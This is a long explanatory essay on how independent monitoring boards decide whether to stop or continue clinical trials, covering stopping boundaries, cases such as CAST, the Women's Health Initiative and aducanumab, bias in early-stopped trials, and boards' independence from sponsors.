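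The MERIT-HF trial, which tested the beta blocker metoprolol in heart failure, shows how much the boundaries for benefit and harm can differ. DeMets, Pocock and Julian report that its boundary for benefit was 3.5 standard errors at every interim look and 2.05 at the end, while its boundary for harm ran from 2.6 at the start to 2.3 at the end. Doctors had avoided beta blockers in heart failure because they feared the drugs were dangerous, so the planners wanted an early warning. With a harm boundary like that, the heart pill's result of 2.4 standard errors would be on or very near the line.

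A looser boundary for harm does not weaken the protection against false claims of benefit, because a trial stopped for harm will not report a benefit. It does make it easier to abandon a harmless drug that might have had other uses, so DeMets, Pocock and Julian still want a threshold for harm stricter than the usual 5% level. They also think the gap between the thresholds for harm and benefit should depend on how widely doctors already use the drug. Weak evidence of harm may be enough to end the testing of a new drug, but it will not persuade doctors to give up an old one they trust.

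The FDA's guidance mentions another exception. If a drug seems to be improving the main outcome while some other risk increases, the board may want a precise estimate of that risk, because doctors and patients will have to weigh it against the benefit.

Some harms appear within months, but DeMets, Pocock and Julian describe a slower pattern as more typical, in which the results get a little worse at each board meeting. The hard decisions come after the trial has lost any realistic chance of showing a benefit but before it has enough evidence to show harm, which it may never have.

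Even if the heart pill works exactly as planned from now on, its trial has only about a 2% chance of showing a significant benefit. With 100 of the 250 deaths recorded and a z-score of −2.4, the B-value is −2.4 × √0.4, or −1.52. To finish at 1.96, it must rise by 3.48 over the rest of the trial, but the planned effect would raise it by only 1.94 on average. The board could therefore recommend stopping without deciding whether the pill is killing people.

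Whether it should stop there depends on who else is taking the drug. Nobody outside trials takes the heart pill, so doctors don't need to know whether it is harmful or merely useless. DeMets, Pocock and Julian would therefore consider ruling out any worthwhile benefit enough reason to stop. If thousands of people were already taking the pill on prescription, the three would want the board to find out whether it was harmful. They would want the same for a drug that makes patients feel better. Someone with severe heart failure might accept a slightly higher risk of death to be able to climb the stairs, but only if she knows the risk can she make that choice.

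While the board waits, patients in the trial keep taking a drug without knowing that the board no longer expects it to prolong their lives. The serious argument for waiting is that the trial's answer will protect more people outside it. But this puts the interests of future patients ahead of those of the people the board was set up to protect, and the argument gets weaker each time the board meets and finds that the trend is worse.

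While a board waits to see whether a bad trend continues, it can meet more often, as the spending function allows. It can also calculate repeated confidence intervals, which are wider than ordinary ones to account for the number of times the board looks at the data. An interval entirely below the smallest worthwhile benefit rules out a useful effect, and one entirely on the wrong side of zero shows harm. The board can also recommend a lower dose or take one group of patients off the drug. It has to remember that bad trends often fade. In one large trial of a heart drug, an early trend toward harm of two standard errors ended as a 15% reduction in deaths.

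### Should the boundary decide?

The statisticians who built these methods don't think a board should simply obey them. DeMets and Lan warn against treating them as absolute rules, and Ciolino and colleagues say interim analyses should generally not be binding. Pocock wrote in 1978 that the final decision would be subjective, with statistical evidence as a primary factor. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the current standard for reporting randomised trials, uses the term "stopping guidelines".

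A fixed stopping rule still has important advantages. Pocock surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Without a rule, organisers decide how much evidence is enough after they have seen it, and they may badly want the drug to work. A boundary set in advance takes that decision away from them. It also helps when a company presses for an early announcement, because the board can point to a threshold the company accepted.

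Much of the disagreement goes away once one asks which way the board is departing from the rule. If the pill crosses the boundary for benefit but the board continues the trial to collect more safety data, the false positive rate does not rise, provided the trial must still meet its final threshold. If the board declares a benefit before the pill reaches the boundary, the false positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%. Stopping early for harm or futility creates no false claims of benefit. A board can therefore treat crossing the boundary as necessary but not always sufficient for stopping for benefit, and use its judgment freely about the rest. The FDA similarly advises boards to recommend stopping for benefit only when the data are compelling and the risk of a false positive is acceptably low.

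The board needs judgment because a stopping boundary usually covers a single outcome. A drug may cut deaths but damage the liver. Or a trial may clearly show that a drug works for three years when patients will take it for ten, which was one of the board's worries in the beta blocker trial.

The data may also be unreliable. Some hospitals report late, and the deaths not yet reported may not be split evenly between the groups. Patients may have dropped out of one group more than the other, or stopped taking their tablets. New patients also keep enrolling while statisticians prepare the analysis. In a Brazilian stroke trial that crossed its boundary after 174 patients had completed follow-up, 221 had joined by the time enrolment stopped. The result held when the investigators included all 221, but a board can't be sure of that when it votes.

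Anyone who divides a trial's patients into enough categories will find one in which the drug looks dangerous, so DeMets, Pocock and Julian recommend testing whether the effect in a subgroup really differs from the effect in everyone else. They would stop all or part of a trial because of a subgroup only in the most exceptional circumstances. They describe one board that did so. Among patients taking a certain kind of diuretic, 35 on a drug for poor leg circulation had died, compared with 15 on placebo, and there was no such difference among the other patients.

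Evidence from outside the trial can also affect the decision. The board of one trial of beta-carotene for preventing lung cancer recommended stopping before the results met the trial's stopping criteria, because an earlier trial had found the same harm. Conversely, a board may reasonably want stronger evidence before it abandons a drug that did well in earlier trials. Bayesian methods can make the role of earlier evidence explicit by combining it with the new results in one calculation, but the members still have to agree on how much weight to give it.

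The FDA firmly holds that a board with access to unblinded data should not redesign the trial. If outside evidence suggests a different main outcome, for example, the company or the steering committee should propose the change, because they don't know which outcome favors the drug so far.

When boards rely on judgment, two competent boards might disagree about the same figures, and outsiders can't check the reasoning until the trial is over. DeMets, Pocock and Julian point out that boards rarely get a second chance. A mistaken stop can ruin a good drug's reputation, and a premature claim of success may leave nobody willing to run the trial that would settle the matter. But they add that a board cannot wait for evidence that nobody would dispute. The best protection is probably to write the stopping boundary and the reasons for departing from it into the charter before anyone has seen a result,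 and to publish both afterwards.

### When the members disagree

The FDA largely leaves each board's charter to determine how members' opinions become one recommendation. The charter should say who votes and define a quorum that includes both scientific and other members. The board's own biostatistician votes, but the independent statistician who prepares and presents the figures is not a member.

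Boards generally try to reach a consensus and vote only if they fail. One reason is that their recommendation is only advice, and a company that learns the board voted four to three to stop may feel entitled to side with the three experts who saw all the data and would have continued. Discussion also brings out information that a vote would not. A cardiologist may know that certain deaths could not plausibly be due to the drug, and a statistician may know that the difference between the groups is much less stable than it looks.

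Requiring consensus favours continuing a trial, because it goes on unless the board objects. If five members want to stop and two want to wait for the next meeting, the trial continues for another six months or more. A majority vote prevents this, but on a board of five with a quorum of three, two people could then end a trial that took years to set up. A charter could address both risks by setting different voting thresholds for harm and benefit, as stopping boundaries do. It might let a simple majority recommend pausing enrolment when patients seem to be coming to harm, but require near-unanimity to recommend stopping because the drug works.

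The FDA recommends that a board keep minutes of its closed sessions and record the reasons for its recommendations. The agency may ask for these records after the trial ends, so it may read the arguments of a member who wanted to stop the trial but was overruled.

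## Were past decisions to stop a trial, or to let it run, right?

Most of the well-known decisions look sound in hindsight. The clearest exception came in 2019, when a company stopped two Alzheimer's trials for futility and then found that one of them might have succeeded. A board can also decide sensibly and still be wrong, because chance may have a large effect on the data it sees. Judging a decision fairly therefore requires considering what the members knew at the time as well as what later data showed.

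### Stopping for harm

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, although nobody had shown that this saved lives. The FDA approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review).

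In June 1987 NIH's heart institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a registry entry, 27 centres planned to randomise 4,400 patients to flecainide, encainide, moricizine or placebo. Each patient first took the drugs openly, and only those whose extra heartbeats subsided were randomised, so the treatment had seemed to work in everyone who was compared.

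By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 people and randomised 1,727 of them, according to their *Preliminary report* (1989). Of the 730 patients on flecainide or encainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. The rough formula from the heart pill trial gives a z-score of about 3.85 for this difference. The planners had evidently not expected more deaths on the drugs, because they had designed a one-sided test for benefit only. In April the board advised stopping both drugs, and the institute did so.

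In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Two-thirds of the deaths came from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that the companies' records on more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of so serious an effect. The flecainide review, however, describes earlier reports of worsened rhythms, mainly in people with diseased hearts. Doctors naturally blame the heart attack when a survivor dies suddenly, so a placebo group was needed to show that the drugs were to blame, and a monitoring board was needed to see it while the trial was running.

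The decision on moricizine was harder. By the spring of 1989 only 272 patients had entered that part of the trial, too few to judge the drug, and the board let it continue. The investigators stopped it in August 1991 because, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: First CAST ... Then CAST-II*, too many patients had died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and it had little chance of improving survival later. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 others. A sceptic could say that the board should have stopped moricizine in 1989, after seeing two similar drugs kill people, but doctors might then simply have switched their patients to it, untested.

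The institute announced the 1989 result through the press before doctors could read a scientific report, so many had little to tell frightened patients. Doctors may also have applied the result too widely since. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. This criticism of the guidelines does not undermine the board's decision about heart attack survivors.

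The board of the Women's Health Initiative faced a slower and less certain harm. Between 1993 and 1998 this NIH programme randomised 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to placebo or to oestrogen plus a progestin, a combination that millions of women took after menopause. Many doctors believed the hormones protected the heart. The trial's main outcome for benefit was coronary heart disease and its main outcome for harm was breast cancer, according to *Menopausal hormone therapy and primary liver cancer*, a follow-up of the same women.

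In 2000 and 2001 the board recommended telling the women that the hormones no longer seemed likely to protect their hearts, but it let the trial run because the overall balance of risks remained unclear. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, an account of an Estonian hormone trial, describes these decisions. In 2002 the breast cancer comparison crossed its boundary for harm, and NIH stopped the trial in July, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. By then the hormone group had 166 invasive breast cancers and 164 coronary events, compared with 124 and 122 in the placebo group. That was about eight more breast cancers and seven more coronary events for every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year. Strokes and blood clots in the lung were also more common on the hormones, while hip fractures and bowel cancers were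 less common.

Janet Wittes, a statistician on the board, and her colleagues later described how the members had agonised over this. In a passage quoted in PLOS Blogs' *The Mess That Trials Stopped Early Can Leave Behind*, they explain that when doctors already accept a treatment, only unequivocal evidence changes practice. The same reasoning led DeMets, Pocock and Julian to want stronger proof against an established drug. But waiting for such evidence meant that, for two years, women kept taking pills that the board no longer expected to provide the main benefit. Telling them was a reasonable compromise, and few left the trial.

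The decision to stop the hormone trial still looks right, because the extra breast cancers persisted in later follow-up and the trial had already answered its main question, whether the hormones prevent heart disease. The conclusions people drew from it are more doubtful. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a recent review, points out that the absolute risks were small, that deaths from all causes did not differ between the groups, and that most of the women had started treatment long after menopause. Younger women may face a different balance of risks.

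Stopping also had drawbacks outside the trial. In Britain the Medical Research Council closed its own hormone trial in October 2002. *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* records that the trial's monitoring board had supported the investigators' case for continuing. The American programme's separate trial of oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, ran until 2004, when NIH ended it because oestrogen increased strokes and did not protect the heart, according to *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials*. Long-term follow-up has since found fewer breast cancers among the women who took oestrogen alone. Investigators could learn this because they kept following the women after the pills stopped. Such follow-up recovers some of the information lost when a trial stops early, but it can't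 restore a comparison between people on treatment and people off it.

### Stopping for benefit

Later evidence has supported the decision to stop the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial nine months early for benefit. The trial compared propranolol with placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. About 7% of patients on propranolol had died, compared with nearly 10% on placebo. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy explain in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* that the board considered several new statistical methods and what the consent form had told patients. When researchers pooled this trial with others of the same period, they found a similar reduction in deaths.

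The tamoxifen breast cancer prevention trial left more room for argument. Doctors already used tamoxifen to treat breast cancer, and from 1992 American investigators tested whether it could prevent the disease in 13,388 healthy women at increased risk. In March 1998 the board found that the evidence of benefit had crossed its stopping boundary and recommended telling the women which pill they were taking. In the results that Bernard Fisher and his colleagues published that autumn, 89 women on tamoxifen had developed invasive breast cancer, compared with 175 on placebo, a reduction of 49%. Tamoxifen had also caused harm, with 36 cancers of the womb lining on the drug against 15 on placebo, and 18 blood clots in the lung against 6.

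Once they knew, women in the placebo group could take tamoxifen too, and many did. This was fair to them but weakened any later comparison. Only nine women in the trial had died of breast cancer, too few to show whether preventing these tumours saves lives. That same year, two smaller European trials reported no reduction in breast cancer. A British-led trial of about 7,150 women, IBIS-I, continued with its groups still blinded. After a median of 16 years, there had been 251 breast cancers on tamoxifen and 350 on placebo, a reduction of 29%, and 31 deaths from breast cancer on tamoxifen and 26 on placebo.

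The board was right that tamoxifen prevents breast cancer, though the true effect is probably smaller than the headline 49%. That figure and the 29% are not directly comparable, because the women and the length of follow-up differed. The American trial still found a 43% reduction after seven years, despite the switching. The main question the early stop left open is whether the drug lengthens the lives of healthy women, which matters a great deal to a woman weighing a lower risk of one cancer against a higher risk of another.

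Stopping a trial early for benefit can also mislead. PLOS Blogs describes a European trial of interferon beta-1b for secondary progressive multiple sclerosis, the stage at which disability worsens steadily. The trial ended two years early with apparently clear evidence that the drug slowed the disease. A North American trial of the same drug was already under way, with hundreds of patients on placebo. Its board reviewed that trial's own data and let it continue, then advised stopping for futility in 1999. It took another large trial to settle that the drug does not delay disability. The North American board had the harder job, because it had to keep people on placebo while doctors elsewhere believed that a treatment existed.

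### Letting a trial run

The CHARM programme tested candesartan, a blood pressure drug, in about 7,600 people with chronic heart failure. Its three trials enrolled different kinds of patient, but there was one stopping criterion for the programme as a whole. Peter Kleist, a pharmaceutical physician writing in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that at the fourth interim analysis candesartan had cut deaths by 24%, which met the criterion. The board let the trials continue. By the end, 886 patients on candesartan and 945 on placebo had died, a reduction of about 9% that fell just short of statistical significance.

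Since the 9% includes the early deaths, the gap among the later ones must have been smaller still. If the board had recommended stopping, doctors would have believed that the drug prevented almost one death in four. But the same trials found fewer deaths from heart disease, so the drug probably does help, and patients on placebo lost something by the delay. Their loss was modest at most, since there were 59 more deaths on placebo over about three years and some of those came before the interim look. The board couldn't know that, though, and if the 24% had been real, patients on placebo would have lost much more by continuing.

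The decision to continue AML12, a British leukaemia trial, protected patients from a useless treatment. The trial compared five courses of chemotherapy with four. At an early look, 7 patients given five courses had died, compared with 15 given four. Six months later the difference had grown. The board had no formal stopping rule, and it let the trial continue because its members did not believe that one more course could have so large an effect. With all 1,078 patients included, there were 157 deaths with five courses and 140 with four. The trial's statistician, Keith Wheatley, and the board's chair, David Clayton, later called the early result "a remarkable fluke".

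In a trial of tifacogin, a drug for severe sepsis, an apparent early benefit also disappeared. After 722 patients, the 28-day death rate was ten percentage points lower on the drug than on placebo, but after 1,754 patients there was no difference.

In these cases the board's prior beliefs influenced its decision as much as its statistics did. But a board can be wrong to disbelieve a surprising result. The CAST planners could not have imagined that their drugs would more than double the death rate, and a board that distrusted every surprise would have discounted that finding too. This is another reason to require less proof of harm than of benefit.

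### Stopping for futility

Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears a protein called amyloid from the brain, in two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 3,300 patients in all. The interim analysis used data up to late December 2018, when roughly half the patients had been enrolled long enough to finish 18 months of treatment. The plan called for stopping if conditional power was below 20% in both trials. It was, and the company ended them on 21 March 2019, though there was no safety alarm.

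Patients had continued their visits during the analysis, and the extra data changed the results. In October Biogen announced that patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined about 2% faster than those on placebo, a difference well within what chance could produce.

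The calculation's weak point was that, to project the rest of each trial, the statisticians had pooled the two and assumed that the drug worked equally well in both. Combining a trial that was going fairly well with one that was going badly made both look hopeless. The company had also raised the dose for some patients partway through, so those who enrolled later had more of the drug, and the interim analysis left many of them out. The board applied the rule it had been given, but because the results were diverging, there was a good case for looking at each trial separately and waiting, and a non-binding rule would have allowed that.

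Nobody knows whether the benefit seen in EMERGE was real. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted ten to none, with one undecided, against treating the trial as the main evidence that aducanumab works. The agency still approved the drug in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, and asked for another trial. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without completing that trial. In 2022 a similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a trial that ran to completion. That makes a modest benefit from aducanumab more plausible, but the only trials that might have shown it were stopped early.

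Later results have supported the decision to stop a trial of milvexian, a blood thinner from Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, for futility. The companies tested it against placebo, on top of standard drugs, in people who had just had a heart attack or a similar sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. They stopped the trial in November 2025, having planned to enrol 16,000 people, according to Fierce Biotech's *BMS and J&J's blood thinner flunks phase 3, denting big blockbuster hopes*. *LIBREXIA ACS* (Baranwal, 2026) reports that the board looked at the data after 556 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths and judged success unlikely.

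The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) announced the full results in August. Among 14,194 patients, 5.4% of those on milvexian (384 people) and 5.1% of those on placebo (365) had one of these events. The plausible effect ranged from 9% fewer events on the drug to 21% more, so a worthwhile benefit was very unlikely. This confirms the decision less strongly than it seems to, because about three-quarters of the final events were already in the interim analysis. But the 193 later events showed no sign of a reversal like the one seen with aducanumab.

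RTTNews' *Bristol Myers Squibb, J&J Discontinue Phase 3 Librexia ACS Study of Milvexian* reports that the board recommended continuing the drug's other trials, in stroke prevention and in atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). Bayer's experience with asundexian, which works in the same way, suggests that this was wise. According to BioSpace's *Bayer wins first-in-class FDA nod for blood thinner*, Bayer stopped its atrial fibrillation trial in 2023 for lack of efficacy, but its stroke trial continued and found 26% fewer ischaemic strokes, those caused by a blocked artery. The FDA has since approved asundexian for that use.

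It is too early to judge the decision in CAPTIVA, a US-funded trial in people whose stroke came from a severely narrowed artery in the brain. The trial planned to give up to 1,683 patients aspirin with one of three other drugs: ticagrelor, low-dose rivaroxaban, or the usual clopidogrel. In February 2026 NIH announced that it had accepted its board's advice to drop rivaroxaban because of more safety events and evidence of futility. According to the trial's website, the decision came in January, at the end of the planned first stage.

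NIH gave no figures, and the investigators do not appear to have published any since. They have good reason to hold them back, because the other two groups are still in a blinded comparison, and results for rivaroxaban against clopidogrel would reveal how patients on clopidogrel were doing. DataLookout's *Comparison of Anti-coagulation and Anti-Platelet Therapies for Intracranial Vascular Atherostenosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, now lists the trial as no longer recruiting and its completion date as January 2027 instead of May 2028, so the figures may come out next year.

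Boards sometimes stop a trial because of weak evidence of harm combined with weak prospects of success. In September 2025 a board ended a German and Austrian trial of blood-thinning combinations for people with both atrial fibrillation and acute coronary disease, after 602 patients. The protocol had no formal interim analysis, and deaths had not reached the stopping criterion. *Dual antithrombotic therapy using potent antiplatelet inhibitors in atrial fibrillation* explains that the experimental treatment was unlikely to prove better and that patients on it had more deaths, strokes and bleeds. The investigators published the board's charter and reasoning alongside the results, so outsiders can at least check the argument.

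### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

In 1999 investigators stopped a trial of bisoprolol, a beta blocker, in patients having surgery on their blood vessels. Of 112 patients, 2 on the drug had died or had a heart attack, compared with 18 on standard care. I.M. Matters' *When trials are cut short, who benefits?* recounts what followed. Guidelines recommended beta blockers around surgery, and hospitals measured themselves on giving them. A later trial of more than 8,000 patients, which ran to completion, found about 30% fewer heart attacks but twice as many disabling strokes and about 30% more deaths. Chance may not fully explain why the two trials' results differed. The later trial used a different beta blocker on a different schedule, and in 2011 the Dutch hospital that employed the first trial's lead investigator dismissed him for research misconduct.

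In 2005, Victor Montori, a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and his colleagues collected 143 trials that had been stopped early for benefit. Half had stopped after 66 outcome events or fewer, and the median reduction in risk was 47%, according to the summary in *The orthopaedic trauma literature*. Trials with fewer events reported much larger effects. Few treatments reduce risk that much, so many of these results were probably too high, but the survey could not measure by how much.

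In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same 63 questions. They followed a protocol published in advance by Briel, Lane and colleagues (2009), *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If completed trials showed that a drug cut deaths by 20%, stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43% (0.71 × 0.80 = 0.57). The gap was large in trials with fewer than 500 events and did not depend on whether the trial had a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the completed trials showed no significant benefit.

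Statisticians replied that a comparison like this creates part of the gap it measures. Suppose, for example, that the heart pill works as well as planned and a thousand companies run the same trial of it. Each trial has a single interim look, after 125 of the 250 deaths, and uses an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. A trial stops at that look only if the pill group has had about 31 fewer deaths than the control group.

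| | Share of trials | Deaths counted | Average lead for the pill | Lead the true effect would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 31% | 125 | 38 | 26 |
| Ran to the end | 69% | 250 | 46 | 51 |

The trials that stop overstate the pill's effect by 50%, because only those with a lucky first half cross the boundary. The trials that continue understate it, because the luckiest ones have been removed. Pooling all thousand, with each weighted by its number of deaths, gives exactly the right answer, so the design as a whole has no bias. But comparing the two groups as Bassler's team did would give a relative risk of about 0.53 in the stopped trials and 0.69 in the others. The ratio between them is 0.77, not far from the 0.71 that Bassler's team found.

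Steven Goodman, a biostatistician then at Johns Hopkins, found in 2007 that estimates from trials with statistical stopping guidelines differ little, on average, from the true value. He noted that the results of a stopped trial have a wide margin of error, which should make readers cautious.

The reply is correct about the average, but it doesn't help a doctor who has only the stopped trial to read. She has one of the lucky 31%, and the other trials may never be run, because a celebrated early result makes it hard to recruit patients for another trial with a placebo group. The calculation also holds only if the pill works. If the pill were useless, about one trial in 400 would still cross the same boundary, and those trials would show 43% fewer deaths on average. Montori suggests waiting for 200 to 400 events, which seems a sensible default. The bisoprolol trial and most of those in his survey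 fell far short of it.

### Whose interests come first?

Goodman's case for stopping is partly ethical, since he asks whether refining an estimate is what the volunteers signed up for. If a treatment saves lives, he argues, it may not matter much to a patient whether it cuts deaths by 20% or 10%, and only the patients on placebo are harmed while the trial continues to find out. One investigator in a British and Scandinavian blood pressure trial strongly favoured continuing after its board raised the possibility of stopping. When a later look at the data again showed more deaths on the older drug, the same investigator, quoted by Kleist, asked how anyone could defend in court letting the trial run for two more years while more people were dying in one group.

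Gordon Guyatt, a clinical epidemiologist at McMaster University, would never stop a trial early for benefit, although he admits that he is in a minority. A trial that stops too soon may give thousands of future patients a treatment whose harms nobody has yet seen. It can also waste what its own participants contributed. The board of a Dutch trial of genetic screening of IVF embryos declined to stop it halfway, when the pregnancy rates already differed but not by enough to meet its stopping rule. The screened women had fewer pregnancies. Some of them would probably have had a baby if the trial had stopped, but supporters of screening would have dismissed the result, and clinics might have gone on offering it.

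Much depends on how far a smaller effect would change the decision. Goodman's argument is strong for a safe, cheap drug that prevents deaths, because patients would want it either way. It is weak for a fifth course of chemotherapy, which may be worth having if it cuts deaths by half but not by a twentieth. The argument for continuing is weakest when the people taking the risk don't know about it. Boards can sometimes tell them, as the Women's Health Initiative did. In 1990, as other trials of the HIV drug AZT were stopping early, investigators in one AZT trial asked their participants whether they wanted to stay, and 74% did. But telling people about an early lead can also encourage the behaviour that secrecy is meant to prevent, and a review of practice up to 2001 found that participants were usually told nothing unless their trial stopped.

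### What can be counted

No public register records what monitoring boards recommend, so any count must start with trials that ended early. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials*, followed 1,017 trials that ethics boards in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Investigators or sponsors discontinued a quarter of them (253), most often because too few patients enrolled (101). Far fewer trials stop on a board's advice. PLOS Blogs estimates, without giving a source, that only a few percent of trials stop for benefit, harm or futility. Montori's team estimated that the share of randomised trials in leading journals that were stopped for benefit rose from 0.5% in the early 1990s to 1.2% in the early 2000s.

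Even these figures count only trials that stopped, not boards' recommendations to stop. If a sponsor rejects such a recommendation, the trial is counted like any other that continued. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends reporting why a trial ended early, who decided, and what part the funder played, which should improve future counts, but only for trials that stop.

Decisions to continue a trial are far more common than decisions to stop one, but they are much harder to see. The board sends a one-sentence recommendation, and the final paper gives the final result. If an early lead disappeared, most readers never learn that there was one. The AML12 reversal is public because Wheatley and Clayton chose to write about it, and CHARM's is public because its monitors did the same. Mistaken decisions to continue are just as well hidden, because the final total includes the extra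 deaths without showing when the board first saw the trend. To find out how often boards are right to let a trial run, someone would have to read the minutes of their closed sessions, which the FDA can request but the public generally cannot.

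## How independent are monitoring boards of the companies that appoint them?

A company testing a drug chooses the members of its monitoring board, pays them, often drafts the rules they work under, and then receives their judgment of its product. It has some reason to choose independent members, because if the trial succeeds, regulators and doctors will ask who saw the results early and may distrust a board made up of the company's friends. A small company with one drug and little money left may worry less about that, so the safeguards shouldn't depend on the company choosing well.

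### What the FDA recommends

The FDA advises against board members having other financial ties to the company or its direct competitors. A cardiologist who advises the maker of a rival pill, for example, would gain if the company's pill failed. The company should also check whether a candidate already sits on a monitoring board for a similar drug.

Board members should have no other part in the trial. They should not even decide whether a patient's chest pain counts as a heart attack, because they know how each group is doing. A separate committee, whose members do not know which treatment each patient is getting, makes that decision.

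Every member should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, so that nobody can suspect the results shaped its rules. Either the company or the board can draft it, as long as the other agrees. The FDA wants the charter to cover how members join and leave, how the company could disband the whole board, and how the agency would learn of such changes and the reasons for them. Otherwise, a company could replace a board it disliked without the FDA knowing.

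The written report, like the meetings, has an open part and a closed part, and the company receives only the open part. Figures for each group belong in the closed part even if the groups are labelled only A and B. The FDA treats such figures as unblinded, and anyone who knows a drug's usual side effects could often guess which group is taking it.

In February 2026 a board followed this routine in a trial of buntanetap, an experimental Alzheimer's drug, according to Psychiatric Times' *Buntanetap for Neurodegenerative Diseases*. The drug's maker, Annovis Bio, presented the trial's progress in the open session. In the closed session, the members and an unblinded statistician reviewed six months of safety data, found nothing worrying and recommended continuing. Annovis then announced in a press release that it had secured the board's "approval". Companies often publicise such recommendations,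 but this one showed only that the members saw no safety reason to stop, and was not evidence that the drug works.

The last safeguard is the statistician who prepares the closed report. The FDA prefers someone from outside the company who knows the trial well but has no say in changes to it. Fleming, DeMets and colleagues (2017), in *Data monitoring committees*, explain how information can leak if this person depends on the company. Suppose the heart pill's board wants to see liver tests by treatment group, and the statistician has to ask the company for the data or for money to analyse them. The company then knows that the board is worried about livers. Fleming and colleagues therefore want the statistician to hold all the trial's data from the start and have a budget for unplanned analyses.

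They also mention a conflict of interest that outsiders rarely notice. In federally funded trials, the same organisation commonly manages the data and prepares the board's reports, and it loses work if the board stops the trial.

Fleming and his co-authors include academics, government scientists and company employees, and their article grew out of a 2015 meeting that drug and device companies helped pay for. Several of them sit on many boards. Their complaints about how companies treat boards deserve more weight because they might be expected to defend the system. They complain that charters have become long and legalistic. Some charters limit the number of meetings, restrict what the reports contain, or confine the board to safety data, so that members cannot weigh a drug's harms against its benefits. A charter can protect a board from interference, but a company's lawyers can also use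 it to restrict the board in advance. Fleming and colleagues want the board to share the lead in writing the charter, and they prefer meetings to begin with a closed session so that members can decide what to ask before the company's staff present.

### Why the members can't all be strangers

The FDA gives four reasons for keeping the board independent of the company. Independence keeps the company's interests from influencing the board. It makes the members more objective, which makes the trial's conclusions more valid. It lets the company change the trial in response to new information from outside the trial without introducing bias. And by keeping the company blinded, it may protect the company from a conflict of interest.

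If another company's trial gives a company testing a heart pill a reason to add strokes to its trial's main outcome, the change is credible only if the company hasn't seen its own results. Companies therefore benefit from a monitoring board that keeps interim results from them.

The FDA also warns against taking independence too far. The researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked with the companies that develop drugs for it, so a strict ban on past contact would exclude many of the best candidates. The agency lets company staff and investigators share what they know with the board, but limits which sessions they attend and which data they see.

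In *Data and Safety Monitoring Boards in NIH Clinical Trials* (2013), the US health department's Office of Inspector General reviewed 44 large trials funded by ten NIH institutes. Staff at all ten said that finding board members was a challenge. The work lasts years and pays little, and a past collaboration with a trial's sponsor can disqualify a candidate. It seems reasonable to accept past collaborations if members disclose them, because a cardiologist who ran a trial for the company ten years ago knows useful things about how it works. Current collaborators should probably be refused, since someone who expects to run the company's next trial has a reason to please it.

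### A company that doubted its board

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly, and few treatments slow it. Pliant Therapeutics, a small Californian company, was testing a drug for it called bexotegrast in the BEACON-IPF trial, which compared two daily doses with placebo in about 360 patients (Inácio, *Pliant discontinues Phase 2b/3 trial of IPF treatment bexotegrast*).

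In February 2025 the monitoring board advised a pause, and Pliant stopped dosing and enrolment. BioSpace's *Pliant Stock Crashes After Suspension of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Study* noted that the company did not reveal the board's reasons. Pliant did not know them. In a later announcement, reproduced in On Biostatistics' *Sponsor's Response to DMC Recommendation* (2025), the company said it had searched its blinded data and found no explanation. It wanted to stay blinded so that the trial could still support an application for approval. Instead of asking for the unblinded data, it invited a panel of lung specialists and statisticians to examine them. The panel would advise the company and then join an enlarged board, which would try to reach a consensus.

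On Biostatistics, a blog about trial statistics, concluded that Pliant apparently did not trust its board. A company that can add members after hearing bad news might keep adding them until it gets a more favorable recommendation. But Pliant's charter provided for the expanded panel. The company also stopped giving patients the drug before seeking a second opinion, so no patients received it while the experts deliberated.

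The panel's review also led to a recommendation to stop, and Pliant ended the trial on 3 March. Pharma Focus Europe's *Pliant Therapeutics Provides Update on BEACON-IPF, a Phase 2b/3 Trial* (2025) reprints figures showing that, after an average of about 17 weeks, roughly 10% of patients on each dose had had an adverse event related to their lung disease, compared with less than 3% on placebo.

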